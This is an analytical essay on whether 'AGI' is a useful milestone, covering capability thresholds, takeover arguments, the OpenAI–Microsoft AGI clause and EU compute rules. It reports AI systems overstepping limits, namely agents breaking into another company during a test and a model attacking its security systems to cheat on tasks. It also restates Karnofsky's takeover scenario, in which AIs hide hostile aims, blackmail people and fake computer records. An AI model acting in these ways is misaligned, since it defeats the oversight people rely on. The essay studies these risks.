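OpenAI's "Critical" level is a capability threshold, which is a level of one dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Its definition doesn't mention AGI, for practical reasons.

Different dangers call for different safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists stricter isolation from other systems, encryption of the model's saved copies, monitoring of everything it does, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests that tried to trick models into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These precautions are sensible for a model that can break into computers. If OpenAI's engineers had known only that Astra was AGI, they would not have known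 whether to guard against hacking, viruses or propaganda.

Serious risks can also come before AGI because AI capabilities are uneven. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that an AI system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. A developer that waited for AGI before protecting its systems would leave a dangerous one unprotected.

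*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), which gave GPT-5 an AGI score of 57%, also separates AGI from particular dangers. It lists other types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "pandemic AI", which can design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and "cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. The paper's AGI test includes judging music and remembering a shopping list, abilities that would be of little use in a cyberattack.

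Capability thresholds don't have to pass the test for risk-relevance either. The chance of a serious cyber attack probably rose steadily as models improved, without jumping on the day Astra reached "Critical". Like a speed limit, the level marks a point in a gradual increase in risk. A company has to act at that point, and the level is useful because the risk is of a known harm.

### Dangers that may need superintelligence

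Arguments that AI could escape human control have traditionally relied on superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* draws on Bostrom to summarise the usual version. An AI far more capable than people could design an even better AI, hack into software all over the world, manipulate people, make a fortune and invent new weapons. It could also predict which attempts to take control would fail, and avoid them.

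Most of these steps work because the AI is much better than its opponents. A single AI with ordinary human abilities would face a great many security experts and generals who are as good as it is. On this argument, the chance of losing control should stay fairly low when AI reaches the human level and rise as it moves well beyond it, which supports Irving's view.

Cotra's milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, also lies beyond most definitions of AGI. She explains in Planned Obsolescence that if everyone died, such a population would need robots to maintain power stations and the buildings that house its chips just to keep running. To grow, it would also have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power plants, and eventually switch to other methods as materials ran out.

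Since most recent definitions of AGI leave out physical work, AI could meet them long before it could sustain itself without people. Self-sufficiency also depends on deployment. If people keep maintaining the power plants, an AI that could have learned the job might not have enough robots when it needs them. Cotra doesn't expect a long delay, because she thinks companies that make AI and chips will automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to. In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

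The point at which AI can survive without people does better on the test than AGI does. AI would then lose a strong reason to keep people alive, so the chance that it deliberately causes human extinction could jump.

People would still be at risk before that point. Cotra allows for a takeover while AI still depends on people. An AI that misjudged its own abilities might attack too early, and a person who used AI to start a pandemic wouldn't care whether the AI survived. Cotra also expects a period in which people still do a few jobs in the chip and power industries and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them. For anyone trying to prepare, a risk that jumps at an unknown moment within a period of years is much like one that rises steadily.

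Hendrycks and colleagues' "self-sustaining AI" is a weaker concept with a similar name. Such an AI can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, but it could presumably do so by earning money and renting computers from people. It could exist well before AI could run a chip factory, and possibly before AGI.

### Whether any dangers arrive with AGI

Morris and colleagues attached risks to the levels of their grid, although they presented these as expectations and didn't measure them. The top two levels in the table are the ones at which they expect most concerns about extinction to arise. (They now call the fourth level "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso".)

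| General system | Compared with skilled adults | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging or Competent | Below the 90th percentile | Misuse and mistakes |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Job losses and economic disruption |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | AI that deceives its operators and pursues the wrong goal |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | The same, plus a military advantage for the first country to have it |

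Morris and colleagues add that "Competent", the level closest to most earlier uses of "AGI", may bring rapid social change, but they don't link it to any new specific harm. This supports Irving's view. However, they match OpenAI's charter definition of AGI to "Exceptional", the level at which the gravest risks begin in their table, so under that definition the table is evidence against his view. Sarma and colleagues describe AGI as "a family of related concepts with different strategic implications".

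Karnofsky's own argument is a more direct challenge, because it doesn't depend on AI being cleverer than people. Training a large model takes much more computing power than running it. Suppose a company trains the first AI that can do any intellectual task a person could do remotely. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year, equivalent to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one, so there might soon be billions of them.

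Karnofsky then supposes that, for whatever reason, these AIs want to defeat humanity and cooperate to do it. He argues that unplugging them might not work, because they would have every reason to behave well until they could win, and by then they might be working throughout the economy. In the meantime, they could recruit or blackmail people to rent servers for them. They could also fake the records that show what a company's own computers are doing. Once they had a safe base, they could build up military equipment there.

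More recent estimates assume fewer but faster copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Each million would then do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, though waiting for events in the physical world would slow the copies down.

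Companies probably could not quickly find useful work for hundreds of millions of new AI workers, so the first population might be much smaller, though a takeover might not need so many. The more important assumption is that the AIs share a goal and act together, which Karnofsky deliberately leaves for other essays. He shows that human-level AI could be dangerous if it had hostile goals, but the chance of disaster also depends on how likely those goals are.

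Irving could reply that hundreds of millions of cooperating experts are a superintelligence, even if no single one of them is. That would keep his claim true, but this kind of superintelligence would then arrive almost as soon as AGI did, because on Karnofsky's account the computers needed to run the experts are already there on the day training finishes. A government that had planned for a long gap between AGI and superintelligence would be unprepared.

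Jaggedness weakens the case for a sudden arrival, because companies already run many copies of systems that can do only part of what people do. But it also suggests another way for risk to rise suddenly. *A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and gives the example of a system that scores 90% overall but can't form lasting memories. Such a system might be excellent at hacking and persuasion but still unable to carry out a secret plan over several months. If it gained lasting memory, abilities that had been manageable separately could become dangerous together.

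That jump would come when AI gained the missing ability, which might not be the last one it needed to become AGI. A more basic objection to using AGI in arguments about catastrophe is that the term, taken literally, covers every human cognitive ability, and many of those have nothing to do with danger. A system that could plan, deceive and hack but couldn't judge a melody wouldn't be AGI on that definition, though learning to judge one wouldn't make it more dangerous.

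Forecasters usually replace the literal meaning of AGI with a more definite test, such as a hard version of the Turing test, a set of intellectual tasks, or the ability to predict what a human expert would write. Some of these are easier to forecast. But an AI that can imitate any expert's writing can't necessarily take over the world. It would also have to pursue goals of its own and have some means of acting on them, so a better test for AGI still doesn't mark the point at which takeover becomes possible.

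### Automated research and the loss of jobs

Automated AI research may be the danger most likely to arrive close to AGI. If AI could do all the work of improving AI, progress could become much faster, which would bring forward every danger that depends on superintelligence.

A simple calculation shows why the last part of the work could matter so much. Suppose AI does a share f of the work a hundred times as fast as people do, while people do the rest at their usual speed. A project then takes (1 − f) + f/100 of the time it used to:

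| Share of the work that AI does | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, and so does automating the final 1%. If the work AI does worst is also what keeps it from being AGI, progress could speed up sharply around the time AI becomes AGI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI research can speed up this much. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they point to the cost of computing, the need to collect data from people and the real world, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. If these bottlenecks took up a tenth of a project's time and AI couldn't shorten them, research could never go more than ten times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong, and they want early warning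 systems for AI that improves itself. But they don't think AGI is the right warning, because AGI and self-improving AI could each exist without the other.

Whether AGI includes automated AI research depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults couldn't improve a leading AI model. Sarma and colleagues describe a much stricter standard, which requires AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Those tasks include AI research, so AI would automate it by the time it met that standard, and probably earlier, since a company can automate its research without AI that is good at law or medicine.

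Even so, automated research makes Irving's distinction less useful in practice. If it cut the time between AGI and superintelligence from ten years to six months, the risks of superintelligence would still come after AGI, as he claims, but people would have to finish preparing for them before AGI arrived.

Job losses are more closely linked to AGI than hacking is, because they depend more on how general AI is. When a machine takes over one task, workers can move to others, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue with AI. But the more general AI becomes, the fewer tasks are left for workers to move to. A system that could learn any cognitive job as quickly and cheaply as a person could also take the new jobs that displaced workers moved into.

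Still, mass unemployment would be unlikely to begin on the day a company built AGI. Employers would need to reorganise their work, and industries such as medicine have rules about who may do what. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread through the economy. METR considers the effect of AGI on jobs and wages uncertain, because it depends on adoption, regulation and how quickly abilities improve. If employers replaced a fifth of office workers over twenty years, or about 1% a year, economies might handle it. Replacing that many in two years would be a crisis, even if the technology were the same.

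Hendrycks and colleagues call the economic danger "replacement AI", a separate term for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A world with AGI but poor robots would still need human plumbers and nurses. By the test, AGI could raise the chance of eventual mass unemployment quite sharply, years before it happened. This is probably the clearest exception to Irving's claim, at least for definitions based on paid work.

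### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a more general reason to deny that danger begins at AGI. They distinguish a system's capability (what it can do when given a task) from its power (its ability to change the world around it). Power depends on what people connect the system to and what they allow it to do. For example, an AI might know enough to run medical trials, but it can't do a medical researcher's job if nobody lets it experiment on patients.

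On this view, no level of capability makes losing control inevitable, because people can always withhold power from a system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to do so, since unsupervised systems that make expensive mistakes are bad for business, and they want regulation where that incentive isn't enough. OpenAI's delays and restrictions on Astra fit this expectation. Morris and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as a choice. More capable systems make it possible to hand over more control, but a company could build AGI and use it only as an adviser.

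Karnofsky expects people to make the opposite choice. In his scenario, they put AI in charge of company decisions, robots and perhaps military drones because it is profitable, and no single step seems reckless. Each company can withhold power from its own systems, but it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute warns in Keep the Future Human that if we develop AGI on our present course, "we will lose control of it". One of his reasons is competition for money and power, so his warning is as much about how companies build AGI as about what it can do.

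Some capabilities are also ways of gaining power. A system that can break into computers can get access that nobody gave it, and one that is very persuasive can talk people into giving it more. In 2026, AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised, including a break-in at another company during a test of their hacking skills. In the title of another essay, announced in Keep the Future Human, Aguirre similarly predicts that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

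To cause harm, a system also has to use its abilities harmfully, and that doesn't always become more likely as it improves. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks along with a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. OpenAI designed the tests itself, and Astra may behave differently elsewhere. But if the results hold up, Astra is more dangerous than Sol when a criminal uses it and less likely to attack something on its own. Calling both of them AGI, or neither, would hide that difference.

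## Where a sharp threshold is needed instead

Contracts and laws often have to specify exactly when something changes. OpenAI and Microsoft used AGI to mark such a change for almost seven years, with a lot of money at stake.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license only what it called "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement through the announcements on OpenAI's website. The contract became public much later, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. Like the charter, it therefore leaves open which work counts and how much of it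 is "most".

OpenAI was clearer about who would decide. VentureBeat reports that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which had six members at the time, would determine when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover a system that the board judged to be AGI. A trusted judge can make up for a vague definition, but this board was part of OpenAI, one of the parties to the deal.

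Fortune (2025) says Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". It also says OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is one occupation, so such an agent would hardly meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". If the report is right, OpenAI was considering an interpretation of its definition that served its own interests.

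A later agreement, from 2023, added a profit threshold to the definition. According to a summary of The Information's report quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This made sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once it could expect its full return. But the threshold is less exact than it sounds. An accountant can check whether a company has earned $100 billion, but whether its systems could earn that much depends on future prices, costs and competitors.

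Press accounts differ on how the profit test related to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra condition, while Futurism describes a separate category, "sufficient AGI", that OpenAI could also declare. OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so a profit condition would probably have protected Microsoft for years.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came sooner, but verification would end its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Verification would also end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which Transformer's *What you need to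 know about the OpenAI restructure* puts at roughly 20% of revenue. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, so each year of delay in verification would have been worth about $4 billion to Microsoft. If two reasonable definitions of AGI were met five years apart, using the later one would have been worth about $20 billion to Microsoft, even without any growth in revenue.

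A panel could fix the problem of a biased judge, but its members would still need criteria for AGI. Transformer notes that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said only that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed.

Two months later the clause was gone. OpenAI's announcement (2026) doesn't mention AGI, but says that payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the deal no longer includes a panel or requires OpenAI to announce AGI.

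| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Access to OpenAI's models through other cloud providers | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |

The Decoder, citing The Information, says the companies reopened the deal because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, so the vagueness of AGI may not have been why they dropped the clause. But in the new deal they replaced AGI with a year and a sum of money, which both sides can check. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, as The Decoder notes, a few months before OpenAI agreed to the terms that relied on an expert panel to verify that AGI had been reached.

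The October agreement did contain one threshold that was more exact. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached, limits based on computing power would apply to Microsoft's models. European lawmakers had already chosen the same kind of measure.

### What the EU regulates instead

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" and does not use the term AGI. A model belongs to this category if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other products, even if it doesn't match human performance on any task.

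"Significant generality" is about as vague as "most cognitive tasks", but the vagueness does less harm because the leading language models are far past any plausible boundary. Only small or specialised models are near that boundary, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a threshold for them. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even above that figure, because it does only one task.

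The Act sets a second threshold at 10²⁵ calculations. Above this, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk, so its developer must test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from). By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above. Engineers might disagree about which calculations to include, but they can apply the threshold without agreeing on what intelligence is.

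The figure of 10²⁵ calculations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and nothing dangerous happens at exactly that point. The Act therefore lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the figure, and lets the Commission apply the stricter rules to a model below it or change the figure.

The EU's approach also gives some support to critics who would keep the idea of generality and drop "AGI". Lawmakers wanted to single out models with many uses, because a fault in one can spread to all the products built on it. They could do this without deciding how close any model was to human ability.

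### Whether anyone should act on a declaration of AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think that a company's declaration of AGI would give nobody a reason to act, whatever definition it used. The atomic bomb clearly worked and soon changed the world order, whereas they expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate effect. People care about AGI because of its effects on the world, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and the effects depend on how people later use it. They think people could meaningfully call a system AGI only in hindsight.

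They illustrate the difference with a future system built like OpenAI's o3 but much more competent. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine and run it. It might beat people at enough tasks to meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn new skills from experience without further training, and it would probably fail badly at many real jobs.

They expect no sudden economic effect mainly because adoption is slow. Someone has to turn a model into useful products, employers have to train staff and reorganise, and governments have to make rules. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it transformed the economy because it continued for decades.

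Narayanan repeated the argument in a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides the process into four phases: better models, products based on them, early adoption, and adaptation, when organisations change how they work. When electricity was new, factory owners tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and changing nothing else, which didn't work. It took 40 years to develop factories that made good use of electricity, with machines arranged around an assembly line because power could now go wherever it was needed. Narayanan thinks adaptation to AI has not really started even in programming, where workers took it up early.

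He makes an exception for a break with past patterns, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. He takes this possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

People who expect automated research to speed everything up start with that exception. An AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise. The resulting systems could help everyone else adapt by designing products, teaching staff and planning new ways of working. Suppose adaptation would normally take 40 years, with 30 spent on work AI could do ten times as fast and 10 on things it can't speed up, such as elections and construction. With AI's help, it would take 13 years. If AI could speed up only 10 of the 40 years, it would still take 31. Much of the disagreement is about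 how much of the work AI could speed up, which nobody has measured.

Some AI optimists accept that part of the delay will remain. In *Why there is no AGI*, natlikethat points out that Amodei, who expects enormous benefits from AI, has written that "the speed of the outside world" limits even very capable systems. Cells and animals take time to grow, so there is a minimum time for developing a cancer cure, however clever its inventors are.

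The argument from slow adoption is quite convincing about jobs and economic growth, but it has little bearing on misuse. A criminal who uses AI to break into a power company doesn't need the company to adopt anything. It also wasn't strictly true in 2025 that declaring AGI would have no implications for businesses, because Microsoft could have lost its access to OpenAI's newest technology. But that loss would have come from the contract, so the exception fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the effects of AGI depend on arrangements people make around it.

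### Which of the six traps affect forecasts

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI is a bad goal for researchers. That doesn't necessarily make it a bad thing to forecast. The paper describes six "traps" that make it harder to choose worthwhile goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

The "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal, is just as serious a problem for forecasters. If one person expects a better chatbot in 2028 and another expects a machine that can run a civilisation in 2060, the average of 2044 doesn't forecast either event. A written definition removes much of this problem, although researchers gave inconsistent dates even when given one.

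Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that vague aims contribute to "supercharging bad science" by leading to claims no result could refute and making it easier for researchers to present a chance finding as something they set out to test. The same problem affects forecasts, because someone who predicted AGI by 2026 can look at what AI does that year and then choose a definition that makes the prediction correct.

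"Generality debt" means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do. This problem matters most for Irving, because his explanation of fast progress depends on generality, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things the word can mean. Two of them are the variety of tasks a system can do and whether it succeeds on tasks or data it didn't see in training. A model trained separately for each of a thousand tasks could do a wide variety of things but might fail at a new one. Anyone who uses generality to predict progress therefore needs to say which kind they mean.

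Two of the traps are more about choosing goals than predicting events. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice as technical when it depends on what people value. Someone who thinks paid work is a poor measure of intelligence can still forecast when AI will do most of it. "Normalized exclusion" means leaving affected communities and other academic fields out of decisions. Forecasters who do this mostly lose knowledge. For example, a panel without nurses could easily misjudge how hard nursing is to automate.

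A field falls into the "goal lottery" when it adopts a goal because of luck or incentives rather than merit. If this has happened with AGI, it may make the term more useful to forecasters. A goal can attract money and talented people regardless of its merit, and knowing what companies are trying to build makes it easier to predict what they will build.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that better definitions might avoid some of the traps, but they expect the cultural associations of "intelligence" and "generality" to keep feeding hype however careful researchers are. They therefore want the field to pursue many specific goals. They accept, though, that strong agreement on a single goal can be crucial for collective action, as with climate change. An international agreement to halt AI development at some point would be similar. Governments would need a threshold that rivals could check,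 even if they didn't share a vision of AI's future.

### Substitutes for "AGI"

Toner suggests four specific milestones for people who expect a sudden change. Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, with AI improving itself faster and faster. AI as adaptable as people could cause massive and permanent job losses. Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people. If AI became conscious, or came to deserve moral consideration for some other reason, people should radically change how they treat it.

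An older substitute, "transformative AI", describes effects instead of abilities. Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This avoids arguments about intelligence, but nobody could be sure that a system was transformative until the transition was well under way. Slow adoption could delay that point by decades. Economic statistics might not settle the matter either. As Toner understands it, some of the people who have thought most about the question expect huge changes that don't necessarily show up in those statistics.

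Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, complete tasks that take days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. This description is more detailed than most definitions of AGI, but checking whether a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner is no easier than checking whether it matches people at most cognitive tasks.

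In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had the narrower aim of picking out systems that might seize power. He called them APS systems, for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands the effects of gaining power well enough to take them into account. A system that can't judge a melody can still be an APS system, so Carlsmith avoids a weakness of using AGI in arguments about catastrophe. But planning and strategic awareness come in degrees, so the category has no clear boundary.

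For analysing the effect on jobs, Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* proposes the "Obsoleting Machine", a machine that produces labour. It could join a team indefinitely and do a whole job, whereas present models are more like consultants one can hire only once. According to the piece, automating 99.9% of a process can be vastly different from automating all of it, because someone still has to be there to do the rest.

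The ratings below are rough judgements, and "pace" means the pace of AI progress.

| Term | Crisp | Risk-relevant | Informative about pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | No | Mostly not, except perhaps for job losses | Yes, because it includes breadth |
| Fully automated AI research | Fairly | Yes, for dangers that depend on superintelligence | Yes, it could change the pace |
| AI as adaptable as people | No | Yes, for job losses | Yes, it would need less training for each task |
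| Self-sufficient AI | In principle, but hard to check | Yes, for extinction | Only a little |
| Conscious AI | No | Yes, for harm to AI systems | No |
| Transformative AI | Only in hindsight | Names no specific harm | Only a little, because effects lag |
| Powerful AI | No | Partly, for misuse and loss of control | Yes |
| APS systems | No | Yes, for loss of control | Only a little |
| Obsoleting Machine | Fairly, for any one job | Yes, for job losses | Partly |
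| Superintelligence | No | Yes, for loss of control | Only as a direction |
| More than 10²⁵ calculations | Yes | Weakly | Partly, because compute drives progress |

The compute threshold is the easiest to apply because compute is an input that a developer can estimate before training starts. Milestones closer to the harm are harder to check in time. To prove that AI was self-sufficient, for example, people would have to stop maintaining power stations and see whether AI could keep them running.

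Toner also recommends describing vivid outcomes, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. The best-known example, "all the humans are dead", is a completely clear milestone, but nobody could use it to make a decision. Such examples help a listener understand how large a change the speaker expects.

Fully automated AI research is probably the best of these substitutes to use for prediction and warning. It would directly affect the pace of progress, and it has a natural end point, when no people are left doing the work. But it may come too late to serve as a trigger, because research could become many times faster before AI does all of it. A government would want to act well before then, perhaps when AI does half the work, but half of research is much harder to define than all of it. Outsiders would also depend on each company's own account of how much its researchers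 still do.

### Whether the substitutes blur as well

"Superintelligence", Toner's choice for a single term to replace "AGI", became popular with politicians in September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to the Express Tribune. A few days later, according to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees.

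Companies can take all of these measures now, whether or not anyone ever builds AI far more capable than people in most fields. In the accord's title, "super intelligence" seems to mean little more than advanced AI. This loose usage does little harm there, and the two governments can hold talks without agreeing on what to call them. But it would matter a great deal in a treaty that banned superintelligence, because one side could think the ban already applied while the other thought it wouldn't apply for decades.

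Politics can blur a word's meaning long before AI gets close to what the word describes. A government or company may adopt the word because it sounds impressive, and listeners then learn a looser meaning from that use. So the new use of "super intelligence" is weak evidence that superintelligence is near, but good evidence that Toner's replacement term can become vague while AI is still far from what it describes.

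More specific milestones can also be vague. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes, so OpenAI could choose the definition after seeing what its system can do. For instance, OpenAI could call research fully automated while people still chose the questions and approved the spending.

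A figure like 10²⁵ calculations is precise, but it goes out of date. If better training methods let developers achieve the same results with a tenth of the compute, a model just below the threshold would be as capable as one that used to need nearly 10²⁶. The Commission can lower the figure, but it will know when to do so only if someone keeps testing the models below it. OpenAI and Microsoft avoided this problem by using dates, since their payments didn't have to depend on what AI could do. Dates would be a poor choice for a rule meant to prevent harm, because AI could become dangerous years earlier or later than the rule assumed.
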